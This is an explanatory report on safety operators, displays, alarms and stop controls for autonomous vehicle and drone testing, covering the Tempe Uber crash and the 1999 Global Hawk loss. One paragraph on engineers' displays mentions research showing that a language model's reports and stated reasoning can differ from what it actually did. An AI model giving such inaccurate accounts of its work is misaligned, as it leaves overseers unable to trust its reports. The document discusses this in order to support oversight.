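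Air Force investigators named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause. When they repeated the flight in a simulator and kept the link, the aircraft still stalled and landed hard, but they could control it until it stopped. The missed gauge was a substantially contributing factor. A better gauge might have kept the crew from having to decide within seconds, though it would not have corrected the pilot's decision. The pilot and the sensor operator were both qualified to teach MQ-9 launches and recoveries, so lack of qualification doesn't explain the mistake.

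A reading of 6.5 looks wrong only to someone who remembers that the value before takeoff should be −1.0 and thinks to compare the two when every other gauge is normal. If the display shows the expected range beside the value, nobody has to remember it. With an assumed tolerance of half a degree, the line could read "6.5, expected −1.5 to −0.5 before takeoff", or a pointer could stand well outside a shaded band. The expected range has to fit the phase of the run, as do the range checks on mission parameters.

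Massie and colleagues ask for a display of equipment's current state beside its optimal and critical ranges, but only after the operator has responded to a health alert. That would have been too late on the MQ-9, because no alert came until the takeoff run. Values that people check before a run need to be shown with their ranges from the start.

### Alarms and how often they are wrong

With alarms, the operator doesn't have to watch every value. NASA sorts alerts into four classes. Emergencies, warnings and cautions require action, and the crew must be able to see and hear them. Advisories only keep the crew informed and may be silent. For the truck, a pedestrian in its path could be an emergency, the approaching boundary a warning, a weakening radio link a caution, and a completed lap an advisory. If several alerts start together, the system keeps announcing the one with the highest priority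 until the crew acknowledges it. An alarm first sounds 10 decibels quieter than it does on later repeats, so it doesn't startle people.

Prioritizing alarms well doesn't help much if most of them are false, which can happen even when the monitor has low error rates. Suppose a monitor checks for danger at regular intervals, and danger is present in 1 of every 1,000. The monitor detects 99% of the dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of the safe intervals. In 100,000 intervals, the 100 dangerous ones produce 99 alarms and the 99,900 safe ones produce 999, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. The rarity of danger affects the share of alarms that are real more than the quality of the detector does.

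| Case, per 100,000 intervals | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Monitor detects every danger | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Danger in 1 of 100 intervals | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| Two independent monitors must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms improves the result far more than making the monitor more sensitive, which has little effect. Requiring two monitors to agree works best, although it misses about two dangers in a hundred instead of one. The gain depends on the monitors failing for different reasons, because two programs that read the same dirty camera will make the same mistake.

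Before the run, the team should also work out how many alarms the operator will hear per hour. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, it gives about 3.6 false alarms an hour. Twenty such monitors on one display give 72, more than one a minute, and an operator whose attention is already fading will soon ignore them. The team can reduce the number by having the monitors check less often, raising the alarm threshold, or making minor alerts silent.

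Nine per cent, or about ten needless stops for every necessary one, might be acceptable to a team flying an experimental aircraft near people if each stop loses only a test point. The same ratio would be intolerable if every stop left a truck standing in traffic. The threshold should therefore depend on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed danger, and it can differ between two alarms on the same vehicle.

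Operators will want to switch off an alarm that keeps malfunctioning, and NASA distinguishes several ways of doing this. When the crew *suppresses* an alert, the lights and sounds stop, but the text still appears and the system still logs the event. When they *inhibit* it, the system stops monitoring for it and logs nothing until someone enables it again. A *shelved* alert returns automatically after a set period. Suppression suits a test best, because engineers can use the log to check afterwards whether the alarm was correct. NASA also requires periodic reminders of which alerts are inhibited, since a crew can forget them.

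### Whether more information helps

Showing the operator all this could overload them or lead them to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Several recent experiments give more support to the concern about trust than to the one about workload.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions the students saw only how the aid weighted fuel, travel time and the risk of discovery. In the other half they also saw how it had calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With the fuller display they accepted correct advice 91% of the time, up from about 86%. They also decided about a second faster and reported a slightly lower workload.

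The students rejected wrong advice about as often with the fuller display (73% of the time) as without it (72%). The errors were visible, because a condition that the aid had overlooked was missing from its graph. The students apparently used the extra information less often to check the advice than to agree with it faster.

About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. The labels were accurate but brought no overall benefit. Students rejected wrong advice 64% of the time when the aid was highly confident and 74% of the time when it was less confident. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, got a similar result in a simulated task of avoiding ship collisions. Showing confidence estimates beside the advice did not help, but explaining beforehand which features of the situation the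 aid used improved performance. This favours putting some of the explanation in the briefing, where it takes up no screen space.

Letting people choose when to see the fuller display did not make them more accurate. In two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants call up the display for each mission, and they did so on only 41% of missions. The fuller display did not significantly improve participants' overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment. It did when the researchers pooled six experiments, and decisions were also faster, workload lower and trust higher. The improvement again came from accepting correct advice, and the bias towards agreeing grew.

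These students had up to 25 or 30 seconds for each choice and no vehicle moving towards them. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to a safety operator's job. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and gave each one six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. One group had no extra display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected, a third saw the path it planned for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. A failure appeared on these displays as a missing box or a path that ran into the hazard, and no alarm sounded.

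Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than drivers with no extra display and drivers who saw both the boxes and the path. Drivers who saw the path, with or without the boxes, trusted the system more. That is worrying because the system had failed in every event they were rating. The type of display had no direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. Drivers who rated their awareness higher took over successfully more often, which suggests an indirect benefit, but they gave those ratings after they knew how the event had ended. Only twelve drivers used each display.

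Extra information therefore does not necessarily increase workload, although two useful overlays can interfere with each other. Misplaced trust is the more serious problem. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers research on autonomous ships, concludes that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. The less consistent effect on trust is not a drawback for safety operators, because their job is to catch the system's errors and a display that raises trust can make that harder.

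The most useful information is probably what the operator can check against the world at a glance, such as a missing box around a pedestrian. Removing the planned path on the evidence of one small experiment would be premature, because the path revealed the failure at the cones. A team that wants both overlays should first try them in a simulator with its own operators, and include some failures the operators don't expect.

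### The engineers' display

Engineers need much more information than the operator does, because they have to diagnose failures. The Department of Defense uses the term *cognitive instrumentation* for tools that record how an autonomous system perceives, reasons and plans. These tools log sensor readings, the system's internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. Engineers can use these records to tell whether a failure came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

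At the cones, the safety operator only had to see that the planned path was wrong. The engineers want to know whether the camera missed the cones, the software detected them but classified them as litter, or it recognized them but planned badly. Each fault needs a different repair, but knowing which one occurred would not have helped the operator brake sooner. Operators and engineers should therefore have separate displays, even if both use the same data.

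The Department expects cognitive instrumentation to reduce the operator's mental load and help analysts. It also warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming and that, for artificial intelligence components, the data may still not make the system understandable. The warning matters more for an operator who must be ready to brake. During a run, an engineer at another station can watch the internal data and tell the operator about a problem, but speaking takes time, so the team should turn any known sign of danger into an alarm on the operator's display.

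Engineers also have to keep measured data separate from the system's account of itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the reports that software agents write about their work, points out that a generative agent's explanations and behaviour come from the same source. It cites research in which a model's stated reasoning differed from the process that produced its answer. If a language model in the truck reports that it slowed down for a cyclist, engineers can test that report against the camera recording and the brake log. The display should label the report as written by the model.

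## Keeping the operator ready to intervene

A good display does not help an operator who has stopped looking at it. Safety operators have to watch a machine that nearly always works, and people are bad at this even when they try.

### Why people monitor reliable machines badly

An operator's readiness to intervene depends partly on *vigilance*, the ability to keep noticing rare signals during a long watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

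Operators can also become *complacent*, checking a machine too rarely because it has worked so far. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Participants operated a simple simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to notice and correct any faults it missed. The system caught a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of faults for some participants, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

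Participants whose system detected faults at a constant rate caught only 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose system's rate kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very well at either rate, so complacency seems to depend heavily on having other work to do. But the system in these experiments missed at least two faults every ten minutes, while a safety operator may wait weeks for a dangerous failure.

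In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. The operator then has to monitor the system, which people do poorly, and take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine work. Automation also takes away the practice that operators need to maintain their manual skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

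### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was on its second lap of an established test route and had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The road was dry and lit. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

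| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives in autonomous mode | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an object it treats as stationary | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Holds back its response | Looks up |
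| 0.2 | Sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches to manual control in response to the steering | Begins to steer left |

The software classified the woman first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, explains that the software restarted its tracking with each change and so failed to detect that she was moving into the car's path. The car slowed gradually to 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour) before the impact, but the NTSB attributes the slowing to a right turn planned at the next intersection.

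Uber had built a one-second pause, called *action suppression*, into the emergency response. The software held back braking during the pause while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took control. This kept false alarms from making the car brake hard. In the Tempe crash, the pause used up nearly all the remaining time, and the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Even without the pause, the car would not have braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking merely to reduce the force of an impact. At 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour, the car was roughly 21 metres from Herzberg and needed about 23 metres to stop with braking of 7 metres per second squared. Full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 kilometres an hour, or about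 35 if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act.

Uber had turned off Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking for autonomous driving without fully replacing them, although they could have provided further protection. Volvo's driver alertness detection was also off in autonomous mode, when the operator had the least to do.

The operator had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. She had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console, and phone records show it was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also ruled out the operator's inexperience, lack of knowledge of the system, fatigue and drug use as factors, so more classroom training or a shorter shift would probably not have helped.

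The operator was alone in the car. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one, Fortune (2019) reports, while other companies such as GM's Cruise used two. A new display had made the automation simpler to monitor, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one. A colleague in the next seat would probably also have seen the phone.

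The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to Fortune, the Uber unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan.

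This division of blame is a little uncomfortable, because the NTSB also calls prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If so, Uber should have expected it from at least one operator. It already had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during autonomous driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

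### When a better system crashes more often

If operators pay less attention as a system improves, the improvement could in principle make testing more dangerous. Suppose that every dangerous failure the operator misses ends in a crash. Then:

distance between crashes = distance between dangerous failures / share of failures missed

The figures in this table are invented.

| Distance between dangerous failures | Share missed | Distance between crashes |
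|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1% | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 1% | 1,000,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 10% | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 15% | about 67,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 100% | 100,000 km |

A car whose autonomous system fails every 10,000 kilometres will crash more often than one whose system fails every 1,000 if its operator misses 15% of the failures instead of 1%. The crash rates are equal if the operator misses 10%. A system that fails only every 100,000 kilometres does as well with a sleeping operator as the least reliable system does with an operator who misses 1%. The danger is greatest between these extremes, when the system is reliable enough to bore the operator but still needs one to intervene.

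An operator's attention might slip because dangerous failures can be days or months apart. An operator who tests the system for six hours a day at an average of 40 kilometres an hour would meet one about every four working days if the system fails every 1,000 kilometres, or about every two months if it fails every 10,000 kilometres.

It is much less certain that misses rise from 1% to 15%. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, warns that operators must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, but it gives no miss rates. The Tempe crash is a single case, so it cannot provide a rate either.

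Laboratory studies support the direction of this effect better than its size. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Making the tools ten times rarer, from one in ten pictures to one in a hundred, nearly doubled the miss rate. If safety operators behaved the same way, making the system's failures ten times rarer would still make crashes about five times rarer. Fleck and Mitroff later found that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, but an operator often has no time to do that.

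A tenfold improvement can backfire only if the share of missed failures rises more than tenfold, which requires that share to start below 10%. The outcome in the invented figures is therefore possible, but the search experiments do not show it happening. Those experiments used still pictures, so they also did not test whether months of uneventful driving could make an operator's attention collapse.

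Road data would be better evidence, but a team can easily count only the failures its operators catch. It may learn about the others only from crashes or near misses. California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning any exit from autonomous mode, even as a precaution. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Companies now report takeovers prompted by a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. These reports should be more useful for estimating how often systems fail, but they still leave out failures that no driver noticed.

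A test team shouldn't wait for better data before acting on this. It can recheck its operators' attention after each large software improvement, and it should be slow to remove safeguards after a period without problems.

### Choosing and training operators

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published its voluntary guide in November 2019, twenty months after the Tempe crash. The guide covers people inside vehicles designed to drive without human help under at least some conditions. It was meant to complement SAE J3018, the guidance on road tests from the engineering society SAE International. J3018 defines a fallback test driver as someone specially trained and skilled in supervising prototype vehicles in traffic.

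The guide recommends at least three years of driving experience, no serious moving violations in the past three years, a driving assessment, a drug test and a background check. It also recommends interviews and questionnaires to find people who like new technology without being naively confident in it. The consortium offers no evidence that an interview can predict who will still be watching the road after three uneventful weeks, though the recommendation sounds sensible.

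Training starts in the classroom and moves to a closed course, where instructors first show the operator how the vehicle normally behaves, then inject faults that require an intervention. Supervised driving on public roads comes last, and the consortium says nobody should ever inject faults there. Operators later return to the closed course for refresher training because they rarely use some of these skills on the road. This refresher training addresses Bainbridge's concern that skills fade without practice.

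In the gauge-monitoring experiment, people who had seen the automation's reliability change caught far more failures, which gives some support to training with faults. The ship-collision study by Pharmer and colleagues, described earlier, gives some support to briefings. The consortium wants operators to get a list of known limitations and recent software changes at least once a day.

Operators in Singapore described their training in CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions that they 'sit there and do nothing'* (September 2026). Sherman Seng, of the transport company ComfortDelGro, trained for a month in Singapore and three weeks in Guangzhou, where pedestrians walked across the road and motorcycles came at him at high speed to test his reactions. Sarah Ahmad, a former private-hire driver who now works for Grab, had to learn to drive with the steering wheel on the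 left. She found it least intuitive to let go of the wheel and put her hands in her lap.

Both operators told CNA that the job demands constant concentration, and Ahmad said she has to be more alert than when she drives. They probably mean it, but people can't easily notice their own lapses of attention, and passengers had annoyed both of them by suggesting that operators do nothing. Most of the events they recall also involve an overcautious car. One waited for a chicken, and another stayed put when a traffic marshal waved it past roadworks, so Ahmad took over. Such events keep manual driving familiar, but an operator who mainly sees them gets little practice at noticing when a car fails to stop.

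### Breaks and second operators

As a baseline, the consortium recommends a 15-minute break after every two hours of autonomous driving, with longer or more frequent breaks where the roads are complex or the operator has had little rest. It also recommends that companies set a maximum number of working hours in any 24. The consortium says there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety operators, so it refers to the limits in other jobs. US rules limit pilots to eight or nine hours of flight time, truck drivers to 11 hours of driving and train crews to 12 hours of work.

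Those limits were designed mainly to prevent fatigue rather than loss of vigilance. Mackworth's watchers got worse within the first hour, long before a break at two hours. Their performance held up when they alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest. Two qualified operators could try something similar by swapping seats at a safe stop, but Mackworth's result would only be comparable if the operator in the passenger seat actually rested.

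A second operator can also catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 15% of dangerous failures. If their lapses are independent, both miss only 2.25%, and a system that fails dangerously every 10,000 kilometres crashes about every 444,000. But two people on the same dull road may get bored at the same time, or each may rely on the other. If the second operator catches only half of what the first misses, the average distance between crashes falls to about 133,000 kilometres, which is still twice the distance with one operator.

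The consortium recommends at least two people on board during early testing, so that the safety operator can concentrate on safety while a co-driver takes notes and monitors the equipment. This suits the workload, which is heaviest when the system fails often. But operators are more likely to become complacent later, when a company may want to save the cost of the second person. A team that drops the co-driver then needs another way to notice an inattentive operator.

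### Phones, gaze and attention

The consortium's guide forbids safety operators to use personal electronic devices, eat, smoke or wear headphones while the vehicle is moving. A co-driver may not use a personal device while the system is driving. Conversation should be limited to safe operation. The gauge-monitoring experiment supports removing other tasks, because people who only had to monitor did very well. But they had failures to find regularly, and an operator's mind might wander during an uneventful hour on the road even without a phone. The conversation rule is also hard to follow when a test carries passengers, because they may ask the safety operators about their role, as passengers in Singapore do.

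A ban needs somebody to enforce it. The consortium says that companies should monitor and record the operator's state, with real-time warnings about alertness, gaze, head position and hands near the wheel, depending on the system. If the equipment gives no such warnings, the company should periodically review the recordings. A live warning is far better for a case like Tempe, because reviewing earlier trips might have revealed a habit of looking at the phone but could not have made the operator look up before the crash. The consortium adds that the monitoring equipment should be mature technology, so that the team isn't testing two unproven systems at once.

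Gaze monitoring can miss a lack of readiness, because an operator may watch a hazard and still not intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers had received instructions on the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

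A camera can therefore detect an operator watching television, but not one who watches the road and trusts the car too much. Practice with real failures on a closed course seems a more promising way to reduce that overtrust than another reminder, though this experiment used instructions and did not test such practice.

### What current rules require

*Recommendations for European framework for testing on public roads* (Hidalgo, Luján and colleagues, 2025) proposes common rules for European countries, whose testing laws now differ. Under its proposal, the safety operator would remain engaged at all times, look for problems that the vehicle might not detect, and be able to take control at any moment. The amount of training would depend on the maturity of the system and its safety concept. Permit applicants would have to describe the training and certify that their operators had received it.

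California adopted binding rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), although some provisions take effect later (Land Line, *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). Companies must still test with a safety operator before they may test without one.

| Safeguard | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, 2019 | Hidalgo and colleagues, 2025 | California DMV, 2026 |
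|---|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Three years' experience and no serious recent violations | Valid licence for the vehicle | Three years' licence, at most one violation point, no impaired-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Classroom, closed course with faults, supervised road driving | Suited to the test and documented | Practical instruction, recovery from hazards, matched to the system's maturity |
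| Hours | 15-minute break every two hours and a daily maximum | No figure | Federal or state limits for heavy vehicles only |
| Second operator | Recommended in early testing | Not required | Not required |
| Gaze monitoring | Part of recommended driver monitoring | Not specified | Not required |

The sections on safety operators covered in the table, from the European recommendations and the California rules, don't include the two safeguards that Uber restored or added after the crash, a second operator and real-time monitoring of attention. A regulator may have good reasons to leave such choices to the company, since a slow shuttle and a motorway truck need different arrangements. The company then has to show that its arrangement works, which it can't do with just a certificate of completed training.

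California's description of the operator's duty is also slightly awkward. The driver must have situational awareness of the driving system and the vehicle in relation to the surroundings, "or" be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take immediate physical control. Read alone, the "or" might allow a driver to be aware of a danger without being ready to act. The DMV's statement of reasons removes most of the doubt by explaining that the driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the driving system, and be able to take over immediately whenever safety requires it.

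California's regulations require a company that uses remote drivers to describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. The sections on test drivers contain no such requirement for someone who spends the day supervising an experimental passenger car from behind the wheel, and this difference is harder to explain.

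## Designing stop and override controls

A stop or override control may fail to act when the operator uses it, or it may act when nobody has touched it. The first error can let a truck run into somebody. The second destroyed a drone that was flying normally in March 1999. Many measures against one error make the other more likely, so a design team has to weigh both.

### What the controls must do

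The operator must always be able to reach the stop control from the normal seat with the belt fastened. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres in each second the operator spends reaching for the button. One simple action should be enough to stop the vehicle, because a frightened operator will fumble with a menu or a confirmation box.

The stop control should also look and feel different from the controls near it. The Predator's nearly identical key sequences for the lights and the engine show what can happen when controls are too similar. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the button to be red and any background behind it to be yellow. A team that adopts these colours should use them for nothing else.

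The stop needs its own wires or radio channel to the brakes or the power supply, bypassing the driving computer, so that it doesn't depend on the software under test. Wherever the system receives commands from both the operator and the software, the operator's must take priority. A simple circuit outside the software should enforce this, because a bug in the driving program could otherwise let it override the operator.

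Operators also need immediate confirmation, or they may look down to see whether anything happened. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) describes equipment at Cape Canaveral that decodes each command at the transmitting antenna, checks it and reports it back to the officer who sent it. This report confirms only that the command left the antenna. The receiver on the vehicle separately reports which commands it has detected.

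After an override, the software must stay disengaged until the operator deliberately switches it on again. If the operator brakes for a cyclist and then lifts their foot, the truck must not accelerate by itself. Releasing an emergency stop button shouldn't restart anything either.

Finally, the team should check the controls before each run. Operators rarely use the stop, so a broken wire can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose a stop develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 days on average. With a check every 30 days, a fault lasts about 15 days on average before someone finds it, so the stop is out of order about 1.5% of the time. A daily check reduces that to about 0.05%.

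The *Code of Practice for testing in Belgium* (2016), from the federal transport department, FPS Mobility and Transport, covers several of these points as guidance rather than law. Tests on public roads need a driver in the vehicle who can control its speed and direction manually at any time, even if the vehicle is designed to run without one. Off public roads, at up to 30 kilometres an hour, a test operator may supervise from outside the vehicle but must always be able to override the automation. The driver or operator must be able to resume control "quickly and easily", though the code gives no figure for either, and manual braking and steering must remain possible if the automated systems fail. Before every test drive, the driver or operator checks that the system and its emergency procedures work.

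### Brakes, pedals and steering

Most drivers brake by instinct when something goes wrong, so the brake pedal makes a good override. A sensor measures how hard or how far the operator presses it, and the software disengages when the reading passes a threshold. Sensors on the accelerator and the steering column can work the same way.

The force needed to override the steering is a compromise between accidental and failed overrides. If a light touch on the steering wheel is enough, a pothole or the operator's knee may disengage the software in a bend, when nobody is ready to steer. If the wheel needs a hard pull, some operators may not take control in time. For production cars with lane-keeping systems, UN Regulation No. 79 limits the force a driver needs to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that is a torque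 of 10 newton metres. Designers can also filter out jolts by requiring the force to last a tenth of a second, during which a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 1.1 metres.

The brakes can start slowing the truck before the operator reaches the threshold, because the truck applies whichever braking command is stronger, the operator's or the software's. The threshold only determines when the software gives up the other controls. Steering can't work this way, because if the software steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, a compromise between the two would steer the truck into it. The operator's steering therefore has to replace the software's completely, even though the wheels may then be at an angle the operator doesn't expect.

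The accelerator is the most doubtful of the three overrides. Pressing it can get a truck off a level crossing, but a startled operator may press it instead of the brake. It seems safer if only a long, firm press overrides the software's emergency braking.

### Disconnect switches and emergency stops

A *disconnect switch*, like the autopilot button on an airliner's control column, cuts off the software's commands but leaves the machine powered, so it helps only if somebody is ready to steer. An *emergency stop* halts the machine even if nobody is ready to take over.

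IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping.

| Stop category | What happens | Example for a driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | The motor loses power, and spring-loaded brakes, if the truck has them, clamp on |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The truck brakes steadily to a standstill and then switches off its motor |
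| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The truck brakes and waits, ready to continue |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a pause. The standard covers industrial machines, so a vehicle team can use its categories only as a guide.

A category 0 stop is the most dependable because it needs only a switch. But cutting the power can be dangerous. A small drone with several rotors falls as soon as its motors stop, and a robot arm without brakes may drop what it is holding. A heavy vehicle may lose power assistance for its brakes and steering when its motor stops. Suppose the truck has no spring-loaded brakes and slows at 0.2 metres per second squared when it coasts. From 40 kilometres an hour, it would roll for about 310 metres after a category 0 stop, compared with about 21 metres if it braked at 3 metres per second squared.

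A category 1 stop avoids the long roll, but something has to control the brakes until the truck stops. If the driving software does that, the stop depends on the software under test. A separate controller can do it instead, backed by a timer that cuts the power if the truck is still moving after five seconds. Normal braking at that rate takes less than four seconds.

### Wireless stops

Someone standing beside the test road cannot reach a stop button in the cab. They can use a hand-held wireless stop instead, but the radio link might fail just when they press it. Designers therefore make the transmitter continually send a message that permits the truck to run, and the truck stops when the messages cease. This way, the truck stops if someone presses the button, the transmitter's battery runs out or the truck drives out of range.

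The team still has to decide how long a gap should trigger the stop. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and 5% of them get lost at random. If the truck stops after three missing messages in a row, false stops will occur about four times an hour:

0.95 × 0.05³ × 36,000 messages ≈ 4.3

If the truck waits for five missing messages before stopping, false stops occur about once in 94 hours. The longer wait adds 0.2 seconds to a real stop, or 2.2 metres at 40 kilometres an hour, which seems worthwhile. In practice, though, messages tend to get lost in bursts, for example when the truck passes behind a hangar, so the team should measure the gaps on its own site before choosing how many missing messages trigger a stop.

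A vehicle that can stop safely can do so when the signal ceases, but an aircraft needs a different response. Global Hawk used a constant monitor tone as this signal, and Norris reports in Flight International that the drone would automatically return to land if it lost the tone.

### How flight termination works

If an uncrewed aircraft or a rocket leaves its test area and nobody can bring it back, a range safety officer can send a radio command to end the flight. On a rocket, the command shuts down the engines and sets off charges that rupture the propellant tanks (NASA, 2023). On a remotely piloted aircraft, it can instead start a preprogrammed landing.

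The standard system around 2000 used frequency modulation, like FM radio. The officer had separate switches for ARM and DESTRUCT, and each sent a combination of audio tones from a set of 20. A typical vehicle carried two receivers, which decoded the tones and triggered termination. Some ranges added a fail-safe circuit that ended the flight if the signal disappeared.

An FM receiver locks onto the strongest signal it receives. The ranges relied on this for protection, because an interfering signal would have to overpower a transmitter of a kilowatt or more. They had also agreed to use a few common frequencies so that a vehicle could fly at more than one range. The Range Commanders Council found that Edwards Air Force Base in California and Eglin in Florida both listed 421, 425 and 428 megahertz. Two ranges using the same frequency and tones could therefore terminate each other's vehicles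 if their signals reached that far.

Termination systems must be highly reliable when someone activates them. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) gives the US requirement as a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. To prove that by testing alone, a team would need 2,995 consecutive trials without a failure. A system that works as designed can still terminate the wrong flight, as happened on 29 March 1999.

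### The loss of a Global Hawk

That Monday, the second Global Hawk took off from Edwards on the programme's 18th flight. It crashed at about 10:14 a.m., some 20 minutes into the flight, according to the Air Force news release *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999). The Air Force said the aircraft had been flying at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) over the neighbouring Navy range at China Lake, Aviation Week reported in *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*.

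Thompson reports in *Time* that the drone, accompanied by an F-16, unexpectedly rolled onto its back at 400 miles (640 kilometres) an hour and dived into the desert. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. The fuel had drained through the wingtips, so there was no fire, and nobody was hurt, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999).

The command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 kilometres away. A team there was testing its termination transmitter for Global Hawk's first demonstration to military users, planned for the following month. Drezner and Leonard report that officials at Nellis did not know a Global Hawk was already flying over China Lake, in an area Edwards was responsible for.

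The Air Force's frequency rules had not required them to find out. Ranges had to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, Flight International explains, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. This had been reasonable for low-flying aircraft, because radio at these frequencies travels roughly in straight lines and the Earth's curve gets in the way. Ignoring hills, the distance to the radio horizon is about:

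distance in kilometres = 4.12 × √(height in metres)

An aircraft at 500 metres can receive a ground transmitter up to about 92 kilometres away. At 12,500 metres, the range is about 460 kilometres, far enough to reach Nellis. A drone 250 kilometres from the transmitter would have come within range at roughly 3,700 metres. Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash* also concludes that unencrypted signals become a greater risk as drones fly higher.

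It is less clear why the drone's receiver accepted the signal from Nellis. According to the Associated Press (1999), the accident board said the drone had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest. Norris reports that a banking turn had briefly interrupted a protective signal. But Flight International reports from the investigation that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. If so, the drone could not have lost such a signal from Edwards.

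The drone was about 75 kilometres from Edwards. If Edwards and Nellis had transmitted with the same power and nothing blocked either signal, the Edwards signal would have been about 11 times as strong at the drone, because signal strength falls with the square of the distance. The Nellis signal could easily have been the stronger one if Edwards was silent, or briefly if the drone's own wing or body blocked the signal from Edwards. Altitude alone is a poor explanation for losing the Edwards signal, because a higher aircraft normally has a better line of sight.

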